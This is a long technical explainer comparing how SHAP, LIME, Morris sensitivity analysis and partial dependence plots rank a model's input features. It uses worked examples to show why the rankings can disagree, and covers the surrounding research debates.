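# SHAP, LIME, Morris sensitivity analysis and partial dependence plots: how they rank features and when the rankings agree

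## What the four methods have in common and what a ranking measures

SHAP, LIME, Morris sensitivity analysis and partial dependence plots are methods for finding out which inputs drive a model's output. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) come from machine learning, where a computer learns the relation between inputs and output from data. Morris analysis comes from work on simulators, which are programs that compute an output from equations somebody wrote down. Partial dependence plots come from statistics. An analyst can use any of the four to rank the inputs by influence. The rankings often differ, even when every computation is correct, because each method measures a different quantity.

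### The model and the kinds of explanation

A trained model is a function f that takes the values of several features and returns a number. ("Feature" and "input" mean the same thing here; people in machine learning tend to use the one word and people who build simulators the other.) Take a wristband that estimates its wearer's stress on a scale from 0 to 100:

stress score = f(heart rate, skin conductance, movement)

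Skin conductance rises with sweating. If f were a weighted sum of the three inputs, anyone could understand its behaviour by looking at the weights. In practice f may be a neural network or a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, and people can learn little about its behaviour by reading its thousands of internal numbers.

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that an analyst computes after training, without changing the model. It is model-agnostic if the analyst only needs to feed in values and record the outputs. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016) describes two ways to do this: perturbing the inputs and observing how the predictions change, or fitting a simpler, readable model to the predictions. *An Efficient Morris Method-Based Framework for Simulation Factor Screening* calls the Morris method "model-free", a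 term simulation researchers use for much the same property.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one prediction, such as why the wristband showed its wearer a score of 70 at 3:15. A global explanation covers a whole dataset or range of inputs, and could help the manufacturer decide which sensor to leave out of the next version. The two can give different answers for the same f. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, warned that globally important features may not matter locally, and vice versa.

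### Choose, change, query, summarise

All four methods follow the same four steps. The analyst chooses some input points, changes some of their values, queries the model at the changed points and summarises the responses. *Sampling, Intervention, Prediction, Aggregation* (Scholbeck, Molnar and colleagues, 2019) names these steps in its title and applies them to partial dependence, Shapley values (the quantity behind SHAP), LIME and several techniques that use finite differences, meaning the change in output when a feature moves by a set amount. The paper does not cover Morris analysis, but Morris is also a finite-difference method and fits the same framework. LIME fits less obviously because its last step is to train a small model. Scholbeck and colleagues count this as aggregation because it condenses many predictions into one function.

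What comes out of the last step is different each time:

- SHAP yields each feature's share of one prediction: how many of the points between the average score and this minute's 70 belong to heart rate, and so on.
- LIME yields a local slope, the weight of each feature in a linear model fitted around one prediction.
- Morris analysis yields the average size of the response when one input takes a step and the others stay put.
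- Partial dependence yields a curve, the average output at each value of one feature.

The choice of points matters as much as the summary, and two methods can rank an input differently while both are correct for the points they used. SHAP and partial dependence usually draw replacement values from recorded data. In Morris analysis, the analyst sets a range for each input and spreads the steps over it. For example, suppose a stress score climbs steeply once heart rate passes 120 beats per minute but does not depend on heart rate below that, and only 2% of recorded minutes lie above 120. Heart rate will look minor when its effect is averaged over the recordings. A Morris analysis with a range of 40 to 200 takes about half its steps above 120, so heart rate may rank first.

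Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) offer a narrower scheme in *Explaining by Removing*. They sort 26 methods, including SHAP and LIME, by how each simulates the removal of a feature, which aspect of the model's behaviour it explains and how it summarises the feature's influence. Morris analysis fits this scheme poorly because it changes a feature's value without removing the feature. Viewed as ways of removing features, though, SHAP and partial dependence are closely related. Computing SHAP values requires the model's expected output when some features are known and the rest are averaged out. Scholbeck and colleagues show that this expected output is a point on a partial dependence function if the averaging ignores any dependence between features.

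### Two literatures, one activity

The methods follow the same basic procedure, although they were developed separately. Sensitivity analysis, the study of how a model's output responds to its inputs, grew out of the design of experiments and took shape in the 1970s and 1980s as computing power spread. In *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*, Morris (1991) asked which inputs have important effects in deterministic programs that have a fair number of inputs and are too complicated for classical mathematical analysis. In *Greedy function approximation*, Friedman (2001) wrote about gradient boosting, a way to build an accurate predictor out of many small decision trees, and used partial dependence as one of the tools for interpreting that predictor.

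LIME followed in 2016, to help people decide whether to trust a prediction or a model. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) observed that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction as a sum of one number per feature. They proved that only one choice of those numbers, the SHAP values, meets three conditions they thought desirable.

In the position paper *Bridging the Gap Between Machine Learning and Sensitivity Analysis*, Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023) argue that interpreting a machine-learning model is sensitivity analysis applied to a new kind of system. They point out that partial dependence is a redevelopment of a way to split a function into lower-dimensional terms, which goes back to Hoeffding in 1948 and which sensitivity analysts already used to divide up an output's variance. Shapley values have also led to recent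 advances in both fields. They further argue that each interpretation method computes how some output responds to some input, so in principle it would also work on a climate simulator, and the Morris method would work on a random forest.

This description of the methods seems right, but it does not make their results interchangeable, as the position paper acknowledges. In sensitivity analysis, the analyst is supposed to specify a "setting" before choosing a measure. One setting is to find the most influential inputs; another is to find the inputs that can be held constant without much loss. According to Scholbeck and colleagues, this is not customary in machine learning, which also lacks a definition of true feature importance, and scores from different methods "often cannot be compared".

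Researchers have since begun to combine methods from sensitivity analysis and explainable machine learning. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) bases a sensitivity analysis on the single-row curves that are averaged to make a partial dependence plot. The survey *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) covers both SHAP and the variance-based indices from sensitivity analysis.

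### From attributions and curves to one score per feature

SHAP produces an attribution, a signed number, for every feature of every prediction, while a partial dependence plot is a curve. To rank features from such outputs, the analyst has to choose how to reduce each feature's results to a global importance score, which is a single non-negative number.

For SHAP, the usual score is the mean absolute attribution over a dataset. For partial dependence, *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) proposed measuring how far the curve departs from flat, using its standard deviation for a continuous feature and a quarter of its range for a categorical one. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) lists the curve's variance, which ranks features in the same order as the standard deviation, and its range, which may not.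 LIME was built to explain single predictions, and its score for a whole dataset is more improvised. In *Comparing Explanation Methods for Traditional Machine Learning Models Part 1*, Flora, Potvin and colleagues (2022) took 50,000 random examples from each of their weather datasets and summed the absolute attributions for each feature. Morris analysis produces a ranking most directly, since its main output, μ*, is already one number per input.

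| Method | Native scope | Output | Units | Usual global score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Local | One signed attribution per feature per prediction | Those of the model's output | Mean absolute attribution |
| LIME | Local | One weight per feature in a linear model fitted near the prediction | Output per unit of the feature, or plain output units if features are coded as present or absent | Mean or sum of absolute weights over many predictions |
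| Morris analysis | Global | μ*, the mean absolute elementary effect (change in output per unit step), and σ, the standard deviation of those effects | Output per unit of the input, usually after rescaling each input to its range | μ* |
| Partial dependence | Global | A curve of average output against feature value | Those of the model's output | Standard deviation or range of the curve |

The units column matters because a feature's rank can depend on the units it is measured in. Converting heart rate from beats per minute to beats per second makes its raw slope 60 times larger, which could move it from the bottom of a list to the top. Its share of the prediction, measured in stress points, does not change. Analysts avoid the problem by rescaling features first, but then the ranking depends on the scale or range they chose.

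The choice of summary statistic can also reverse a ranking. Suppose that over four minutes SHAP attributes +21, −7, −7 and −7 points to heart rate, and +11, −11, +11 and −11 to skin conductance. Skin conductance ranks higher by mean absolute attribution (11 against 10.5), but heart rate ranks higher by standard deviation (12.1 against 11). The standard deviation gives more weight to rare large effects than the mean absolute value does. The example also illustrates the warning about scope, since heart rate has the larger attribution in the first minute whichever feature ranks first globally.

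### Main effects, interactions and correlated features

The distinction between main effects and interactions helps explain where rankings disagree. A main effect is the part of the output that depends on one feature alone. An interaction is the part that depends on two or more features jointly and that no sum of main effects can reproduce. If a heart rate of 110 raises the stress score of someone sitting still but hardly changes it for someone running, heart rate and movement interact.

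Scholbeck's dissertation, *Bridging Gaps in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024), compares two artificial outcomes, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ · x₂, each with a little random noise and with both features spread evenly between −5 and 5. Scholbeck trained a random forest on 200 examples of each outcome and plotted how the prediction for every example changes as x₁ varies. The curves for the sum have the same shape at different heights, while those for the product differ in shape because the effect of x₁ depends on x₂. When x₁ is 3, the product is 3x₂, which averages to zero over x₂. The same happens at every other value of x₁, so the exact average curve is flat. The product has no main effects, only an interaction, and a score that starts from the average curve will put both features at zero even though they determine the outcome apart from the noise.

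Correlated features have values that tend to vary together in the data, as heart rate and movement do. Correlation in the data can occur without an interaction in f, and vice versa. Correlation causes trouble at the "change" step because overwriting heart rate without changing movement may produce a row that describes someone sprinting with a pulse of 55.

A simulator built on physical equations may still give a sensible answer for an odd combination of inputs. A trained model's data contains few or no such rows, so the model extrapolates. In the position paper, Scholbeck and colleagues acknowledge the argument that the extrapolated output is still an accurate record of what the model does, but they ask what an explanation is worth if the model reflects nothing real at that point. The answer surely depends on whether the analyst is debugging the model or studying the wearers.

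### Three things a ranking might be about

Someone who asks which features matter most could want to know what changes the model's output, what the model's accuracy depends on, or what causes the outcome in the world. SHAP, LIME, Morris analysis and partial dependence address only what changes the output.

Measuring how much a feature contributes to accuracy requires the true outcomes, which none of the four methods uses. The standard tool is permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's column, so that it no longer carries information about the outcome, and measures how much the model's error grows. A feature can strongly affect a model's predictions without making them more accurate. For example, if a stress model has picked up a spurious dependence on movement, all four methods may rank movement high, even though shuffling it on fresh data doesn't reduce accuracy and might even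 improve it. Flora and colleagues reserve the word "importance" for contributions to accuracy and use "relevance" for contributions to the predictions. The distinction is useful, but few others follow it; Lundberg and Lee, for example, present SHAP values as a measure of feature importance. The Shapley calculation can also measure contributions to accuracy if it is applied to the model's loss, its penalty for errors, and Covert and colleagues list methods that do this.

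A ranking is even weaker evidence about causes. Stress makes people sweat, so a good model will use skin conductance to predict stress, but drying the wearer's wrist would not make them calmer. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right 94% of the time on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The explanation was right about what moved the output, and it was useful because it exposed a defect in the data, but it did not show what makes a text atheist. An accuracy test on held-out posts with the same defect would probably have ranked "Posting" high as well. Scholbeck and colleagues note that inferring causes from a predictive model requires further assumptions, for instance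 a causal graph, which is a diagram of what influences what.

Methods that all concern the output can still measure different things about it. *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (2026) reports a Morris analysis of Pulse, a simulator of human physiology, with SHAP as a cross-check. The Morris runs measured how Pulse responds to deliberate changes in its inputs. For SHAP, the researchers trained a tree-based surrogate, a faster model that imitates the simulator, on the outputs of those runs. They then summarised how the surrogate's predictions vary with the inputs across that data. The researchers write that the two methods "answer different questions", but both picked out largely the same top three inputs.

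## SHAP: dividing a prediction among features

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a joint payoff among the people who earned it. Suppose a plumber would earn 10 on a job alone and an electrician 15, but together they would earn 30. The extra 5 exists only when both work, so it isn't obvious how to split the total fairly. Shapley's rule gives each worker the amount by which their arrival raises the total when workers arrive one at a time, averaged over every possible order of arrival. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024), in *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence*, list later uses of the rule, from allocating financial risk to identifying key figures in terrorist networks.

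SHAP applies the same rule to a model. The players are the features, and the payoff is the prediction minus the average prediction. If the stress wristband shows 70 and its average output is 40, SHAP divides 30 points among the features.

### The formula and a two-feature example

The attribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i, including the empty set. The symbols mean the following:

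- n is the number of features.
- S is a coalition, the set of features whose values are already known, and |S| is how many it contains.
- v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. With no features known, v is the average prediction; with all of them known, it is the prediction itself.
- v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is the change in expected output when feature i joins the coalition.
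- The factorials give the weight of that change. Of the n! orders in which the features could arrive, it is the share in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Suppose a simpler wristband measures only heart rate and skin conductance, and its average score is 40. Knowing only this minute's heart rate raises the expected score to 50, knowing only the skin conductance raises it to 55, and knowing both gives the actual score, 70. The two features can be added in two orders, each with a weight of 1/2.

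| Order | Heart rate adds | Skin conductance adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate, then skin conductance | 50 − 40 = 10 | 70 − 50 = 20 | 30 |
| Skin conductance, then heart rate | 70 − 55 = 15 | 55 − 40 = 15 | 30 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | 12.5 | 17.5 | 30 |

These are also the plumber's and electrician's shares. Each feature gets what it adds on its own (10 and 15) plus half of the 5 points that appear only in combination. *InstaSHAP* (2025) gives the general rule that the Shapley value splits every interaction equally among the features that take part in it.

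Positive and negative attributions can nearly cancel. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, trained a random forest on 1,189 heart disease records and explained its prediction for one patient. Chest pain type lowered the predicted probability of disease by 0.15, and the slope of one segment of the electrocardiogram raised it by 0.14. All the features together put the patient's predicted probability about 0.19 below the average prediction.

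### Why this division and not another

The case for SHAP rests largely on four properties:

- The attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.
- Two features that make the same difference to every coalition get the same attribution (symmetry).
- A feature that never changes the output gets zero.
- If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every coalition as before, its attribution does not fall (consistency).

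Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness proof takes v as fixed and uses three conditions: consistency, adding up, and a technical condition that gives zero to features missing from the input. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) also proves that the Shapley values are unique.

Instead of consistency, Shapley's own proof used the condition that when two games are added together, each player's share of the combined game is the sum of their shares in the two. Without this condition, rules other than Shapley's also qualify. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) describes one that gives nothing to unused features and divides the payoff equally among the rest, so that heart rate and skin conductance would get 15 points each. The paper cites a game theory textbook that calls the condition "not nearly so innocent as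 the other two". But the condition is easier to defend for models than for games in general, because it makes the attributions for a random forest the averages of those for its trees.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that marginal SHAP gives an unused feature a value of zero, but conditional SHAP may not. Marginal SHAP draws absent features independently of the known ones, whereas conditional SHAP draws them given the known ones' values.

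In either version, a feature can have a SHAP value of zero even though the model uses it. *InstaSHAP* gives the example of the function cos(2πx₁) + sin(2πx₂), with both inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. At x₁ = 1/4, the cosine equals its average of zero, so the SHAP value of x₁ is zero there, but it is nonzero almost everywhere else.

A positive share also doesn't mean that a feature is needed. *MinShap* (2026) considers a chain of three variables in which each is the previous one plus noise, and the outcome is the last one plus noise. Once the last variable is known, the others carry no further information about the outcome. If Shapley's rule divides the 3 units of variance that the variables explain, the first variable still gets 1/3 of a unit, because it is informative in the orders where it is added early. An analyst therefore can't identify the smallest adequate set of sensors from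 a Shapley ranking alone.

### What "absent" means in code

Most models can't run with a value missing, so the software fills the gap, usually with values from a sample of recorded rows called the background data. To compute v for heart rate alone, the software copies every background row, replaces only the heart rate with this minute's value, runs the model on each copy and averages the outputs.

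Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional average, then assumed independent features to make the computation practical, which gives marginal SHAP. Kumar and colleagues point out that the definition and the standard estimator therefore refer to different quantities unless the features are independent. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe a third option, which compares the prediction with a single reference row, such as all zeros or the mean of each feature. Marginal SHAP is the average of these comparisons when each background row is used as the reference.

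The choice of background can change even the sign of an attribution. For a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value is the feature's weight times the distance between its value and its background mean. Suppose the score rises by 0.5 points per beat per minute, and the wearer's heart rate is 100. Against a background of office workers with a mean heart rate of 70, the attribution is 0.5 × (100 − 70) = +15. Against a background of people exercising, with a mean of 120, it is −10. The model and the minute are the same in both cases. (Lundberg and Lee start the sum from the model's intercept, but the attributions add up to the prediction only if they start from the average prediction.)

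SHAP values explain why a score differs from the background's average. Kumar and colleagues add that the average may be a poor standard of comparison, since there may be no possible input that produces it. To explain why a patient scored higher than others on the same ward, a hospital should use that ward's patients as the background.

### How software computes the values

Ten features form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 coalitions, and thirty form over a billion. Exact calculation soon becomes impractical for a general model, so practitioners mostly use one of three estimators.

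**KernelSHAP** turns the problem into a regression. The software writes each coalition as a row of ones (known) and zeros (absent), computes v for it as above, and fits a linear model to the results by weighted least squares. The fitted coefficients are the SHAP values. Lundberg and Lee found the weights by asking which ones would make LIME's regression return Shapley values:

weight(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

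Here C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of size |S|. The weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, so in practice the fitted model must exactly match the average prediction for the empty coalition and the actual prediction for the full one. Very small and very large coalitions count most. With ten features, a coalition of one or nine features has a weight of 0.1, and a coalition of five has a weight of about 0.0014, one-seventieth as much.

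The two-feature wristband example can serve as a check. The coefficients must add up to 30, and the regression fits them as closely as possible to the separate effects of 10 and 15. Those effects add up to 25, which is 5 too low. Because the two single-feature coalitions have equal weight, the regression adds 2.5 to each effect, giving coefficients of 12.5 and 17.5. With many features, the software samples coalitions instead of using them all.

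**Permutation sampling** follows Shapley's story more literally. The software picks a random order of the features and a random background row. It switches the row's values to those of the explained input, one feature at a time in that order, and queries the model before the first switch and after each one. Each change in output is one sample of the switched feature's contribution, and the software averages the samples over many passes. One pass takes n + 1 queries and gives one sample for every feature. Lundberg and Lee found that KernelSHAP needed fewer queries for similar accuracy, but they compared it with a sampling method that estimated each feature separately, which takes about twice as many queries as a full pass.

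**TreeSHAP** works only for decision trees and ensembles of them, such as random forests and gradient boosting. It uses the structure of the trees instead of querying the model. If a split uses a known feature, the algorithm follows the branch that the explained input takes; if the feature is absent, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training rows that went each way. It does this for all coalitions together, without sampling, and adds up the results over the trees.

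TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values for its own definition of v, but the branch counts it uses only approximate the true conditional average. A second version uses background data to compute marginal values, so two analysts can both run "exact TreeSHAP" on the same forest and get different numbers.

| Estimator | Models | Cost of explaining one prediction | Sampling noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full enumeration | Any | 2ⁿ coalitions × background rows | None for a given background |
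| KernelSHAP | Any | Sampled coalitions × background rows, plus a regression | Yes, unless it uses every coalition |
| Permutation sampling | Any | Passes × (n + 1) | Yes |
| TreeSHAP | Tree ensembles | No queries; the work grows with the number and size of the trees | None |

With ten features and 100 background rows, full enumeration takes about 102,000 queries, KernelSHAP with 200 coalitions takes 20,000, and 1,000 permutation passes take 11,000. A global ranking over 1,000 rows multiplies each count by 1,000. That many queries is practical for a small neural network but not for a simulator that needs a minute per run, which is one reason engineers often train a surrogate model first and explain the surrogate instead.

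### From single predictions to a ranking

The usual global score is the mean absolute attribution:

importance of feature i = average over rows of |φᵢ|

Taking absolute values stops positive and negative attributions from cancelling but discards their signs. A feature that always adds 8 points gets the same score as one that adds 8 points half the time and subtracts 8 the other half.

The average also hides differences between subgroups. If movement shifts the score by 10 points for one wearer in ten and does nothing for the rest, its importance is 1, the same as for a feature that shifts everyone's score by 1 point. The analyst can find such cases by computing the average separately for each group.

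The mean absolute SHAP value understates rare large effects in the same way. Suppose a fever indicator is on in 1% of minutes and adds 40 points in those minutes. Its SHAP value is 39.6 when it is on and −0.4 when it is off, so its mean absolute value is only 0.79. It would rank below a feature that raises half the scores by one point and lowers the other half by one point, even though the fever indicator may be the one a doctor most needs to know about. *InstaSHAP* suggests the variance of the SHAP values as a global measure, which would rank the fever indicator well ahead because its SHAP values have a standard deviation of about 4, compared with 1 for the other feature.

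Many analysts show a beeswarm plot next to the ranking. For each feature, the plot has one dot per row of data, positioned by the SHAP value and coloured by the feature's value. It shows the signs and outliers that the ranking hides. *InstaSHAP* argues that colour is a poor way to show how the SHAP value depends on the feature's value, particularly when the relation rises and falls, and recommends plotting the SHAP value against the feature's value.

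A SHAP ranking describes one model, and another model of the same data may rank the features differently. Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023), in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, trained four classifiers to recognise people who had had a heart attack, using ten features from 1,500 participants in the UK Biobank health study. The four models were about equally accurate, but SHAP ranked body mass index last for the decision tree and logistic regression, seventh for a support vector machine and third for a gradient boosting model.

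### The dispute over Shapley values as importance measures

Kumar and colleagues argue that a fair division of a payoff is often the wrong way to measure importance. One of their examples is a model that multiplies independent inputs, each with an average of zero. Every feature then gets an equal share of the prediction, whatever its value. For inputs of 10 and 0.1, the product is 1 and each gets 0.5. This seems defensible, since replacing either input with its average would make the product zero. But the equal shares don't show that one value is a hundred times the other.

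SHAP values can also mislead someone who wants advice on raising a score. Let the score be 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average score is 0. Someone with x = 1 scores 2, so x has a SHAP value of +2, and that person might conclude that a higher x would raise the score further, but 2 is the maximum. *InstaSHAP* answers this kind of objection by saying that SHAP measures how far the function stands above its average, not how the output responds to a small change. The distinction is mathematically correct, but users do confuse the two. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP showed and still used it to judge whether a model was ready to deploy.

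Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang make a more radical objection, based on logic. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values, when held fixed, guarantee that prediction. They think all other features are irrelevant and should get zero. Their paper *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) describes a decision tree with four yes/no inputs where, for one prediction, the only irrelevant feature gets the largest SHAP value (0.172, against −0.120 for each of the others).

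A smaller example, from Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, shows how this happens. The model has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally likely:

| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |

The prediction to explain is 1, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1. The average output is 0.75, which rises to 1 if only x₁ is known and to 1.25 if only x₂ is known. So x₁ contributes 0.25 if it is added first and −0.25 if it is added last. These average to a SHAP value of 0, even though only a change in x₁ can alter the prediction. x₂ contributes 0.5 if it is added first and 0 if it is added last, so its SHAP value is 0.25.

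Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no features. In 62% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one of the 16 possible inputs. This happened in only about 10% of all function-and-input pairs, and an irrelevant feature came first in about 0.16% of pairs. These percentages come from counting all the functions equally, not from models trained on data. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, later found the same kinds of failure in classifiers with more than two classes and in publicly available decision trees.

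One reply is that relevance and SHAP measure different things. In the small example, x₂ gets credit because SHAP compares the prediction with an average over inputs, including some where x₁ is 0 and x₂ matters a great deal. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) defend this position in general in *Null importance*. They distinguish several meanings of "irrelevant", including having no effect on the function anywhere and having none near a given input, and treat them as separate scientific questions. Huang and Marques-Silva anticipated this reply and reject it. They point out that the smallest sets of changes that alter a prediction never include an irrelevant feature, so they think a list with such a feature at the top will mislead people.

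The criticism seems right when the question is what would change this particular prediction, but it is weaker against SHAP as a global ranking. Over all four inputs of the small example, the mean absolute SHAP value is 0.25 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂. Neither feature gets a misleading zero in the global ranking, which correctly shows that both affect the output.

The critics have since moved towards repairing SHAP. Létoffé and colleagues now blame the choice of v. They keep Shapley's formula but derive a new v from the logical definition of an explanation. A simple v of this kind is 1 if fixing the coalition's values guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. With this v, Shapley's formula gives x₁ the whole payoff in the small example and x₂ nothing.

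## LIME: fitting a linear model around one prediction

KernelSHAP's regression comes from LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues had published a year earlier with different weights. The idea behind LIME is that even a complicated model may behave almost linearly close to a single case. To explain why the stress wristband showed 70 at 3:15, the software does the following:

1. It draws several thousand perturbed rows, which are artificial minutes with their own values for heart rate, skin conductance and movement.
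2. It runs the wristband's model on each row and records the score.
3. It gives each row a weight, which is larger the closer the row is to the real minute.
4. It fits a linear model to the scores, with a penalty that keeps the linear model simple.
5. It reports the linear model's coefficients as the explanation.

Formally, the explanation of a case x is the linear model g that minimises

Σ πₓ(z) × [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g), where πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / w²)

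- z is a perturbed row, and z′ is the same row in the form that the user will see. For example, z might contain a heart rate of 104 and z′ only a yes or no to "heart rate above 85".
- f(z) − g(z′) is the linear model's error on that row.
- πₓ(z) is the exponential kernel, which sets the row's weight. D is the distance between the row and the case, and w is the kernel width. A row at distance w gets a weight of 0.37, and a row at twice that distance gets 0.02.
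- Ω(g) is the penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues simply ruled out any linear model with more than K features. They chose the K features with the lasso, a regression that drives small coefficients to zero, and then refitted by least squares.

### What the standard software does

The documentation of the standard LIME package lists these defaults for tabular data:

| Setting | Default | Effect |
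|---|---|---|
| Binning | Cuts each continuous feature into quartiles, four ranges with equal numbers of training rows | Coefficients compare ranges instead of measuring slopes |
| Sampling | Uses the training data's statistics | Rows spread over the whole dataset |
| Number of rows | 5,000 | More rows reduce random variation but cost more queries |
| Kernel width | 0.75 × √(number of features) | Distant rows keep much of their weight |
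| Features reported | At most 10 | The rest get no coefficient |
| Regression | Ridge, which penalises the sum of squared coefficients | Little shrinkage at the default width, more with a narrow kernel |

LIME samples from across the data, not just near the case being explained. With binning on, the software picks a random quartile for each feature separately and then a value within it, so some rows describe combinations that never occur in the data. The case affects only the weight given to each row and the yes/no coding of each feature ("same quartile as the case, or not").

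The weights do not restore much locality. The software computes each weight as exp(−D²/2w²), which is the square root of the kernel above. When binning is on, D² is the number of features whose quartile differs from the case's. At the default width, a row that differs in every feature still has a weight of 0.41, compared with 1 for a row that matches in all of them, regardless of the number of features.

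The user can limit the number of features in the linear model. If the limit is six or fewer, the software adds features one at a time. If it is higher, the software first fits a model with all the features, then keeps those with the largest product of coefficient and value.

Researchers often change these settings. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) used 200 rows and a kernel width of 0.1. Two papers that both report "LIME" results may therefore have measured different things. Coefficients also vary between runs with identical settings because the rows are random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this and other sources of uncertainty.

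### Binned coefficients and slopes

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, derived what the default coefficients converge to as the number of rows grows, ignoring the ridge penalty. Their formula amounts to a difference between two averages:

coefficient = average output with the feature in the case's quartile − average output with it in any other quartile

Both averages give more weight to rows whose other features match the case. If the model has no interactions, the other features cancel out and the kernel width makes no difference.

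With binning off, the coefficient is a slope instead. The software standardises each feature first, so the slope is the change in output per standard deviation of that feature. Salih and colleagues interpret a LIME weight as the effect of a one-unit change with the other features held fixed, but this is wrong for the default coefficients, which use binned features.

Suppose a stress score rises by exactly 0.5 points per beat per minute, and heart rate has a standard deviation of 14 beats. The two kinds of coefficient are then:

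| Wearer's quartile | Average heart rate in it | Binned coefficient | Slope per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 60 | −10.8 | 7 |
| Second | 70 | −4.2 | 7 |
| Third | 80 | +2.5 | 7 |
| Highest | 95 | +12.5 | 7 |

For the highest quartile, the calculation is 0.5 × (95 − 70), where 70 is the average of the other three quartiles. The slope describes the model's sensitivity to heart rate, which is the same for everyone here, whereas the binned coefficient describes the effect of this wearer's heart rate being in its quartile rather than the other three, so it is closer to a SHAP value. For a linear model, it is about 4/3 of the SHAP value for someone whose heart rate is the average of that quartile.

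Binning also means that everyone in the same quartiles gets the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. Wearers with heart rates of 90 and 130 beats per minute may both be in the highest quartile, but a tiny change in heart rate can move someone into another quartile and abruptly change the coefficient. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that these abrupt changes may explain why other researchers found very different LIME explanations for similar cases.

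### One curve, two slopes

With binning off, the kernel width can change a ranking even when the model has no interactions. Suppose an alarm score equals x², where x is heart rate measured in standard deviations from its training average, so very fast and very slow pulses both raise the score. For a wearer with x = 2, the score is 4 and the curve's slope is also 4.

The software draws x from a normal distribution centred at 0 and weights each value by its closeness to 2. The weighted values follow another normal distribution, centred at 2/(1 + w²). The straight line that best fits x² has a slope of twice that centre.

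| Kernel width | Centre of the weighted rows | LIME's slope | Line's value at x = 2 | Local R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (narrow) | 1.6 | 3.2 | 4.04 | 0.96 |
| 2 (wide) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.24 | 0.29 |

A second standardised feature that contributes 2 points per standard deviation would have a LIME slope of 2 at any kernel width, so heart rate would rank first with the narrow kernel and second with the wide one. At the default width for two features, about 1.06, the slope for heart rate is 1.88. Heart rate would narrowly rank second, even though the model is twice as sensitive to heart rate as to the second feature at the wearer's position.

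Part of the problem is that LIME draws the rows around the training average. The software can draw them around the explained case instead, but only with binning off. In this example, that option gives the correct slope of 4 at any width, because the errors on the two sides of a parabola cancel. *LIME and Neighborhood*, a chapter of a seminar book from LMU Munich, cites Laugel and colleagues (2018), who also prefer sampling near the case to sampling widely and then weighting.

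The kernel width would still matter for most curves. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) gives a lower bound on a linear surrogate's error that grows with the curvature and the square of the neighbourhood's radius. This favours a narrow kernel, and *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) argues that LIME's default is too wide to be truly local. In its experiments, LIME's fit got worse quickly as the width increased.

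Garreau and von Luxburg recommend wide kernels and consider LIME's default width satisfactory. They showed that the coefficients of binned features all shrink to zero as the kernel width approaches zero, and that a coefficient can change sign at intermediate widths. A wide kernel avoids these problems, but the coefficients then describe the model's average behaviour over much of the dataset more than its behaviour near the case being explained.

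There is usually no correct answer to tune the kernel width against. *Regional Explanations* (2026) illustrates this with 1,000 German credit records. The researchers trained a random forest on 80% of the records and computed LIME coefficients for the rest at two widths. A slight change in width could change the coefficients a lot.

### When a feature the model uses gets a coefficient near zero

Garreau and von Luxburg proved that LIME's coefficient for a feature the model doesn't use converges to zero. Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME finds the features a model does use. They trained product-review classifiers that used at most ten words in any review, and LIME's ten-word explanations recovered over 90% of those words on average.

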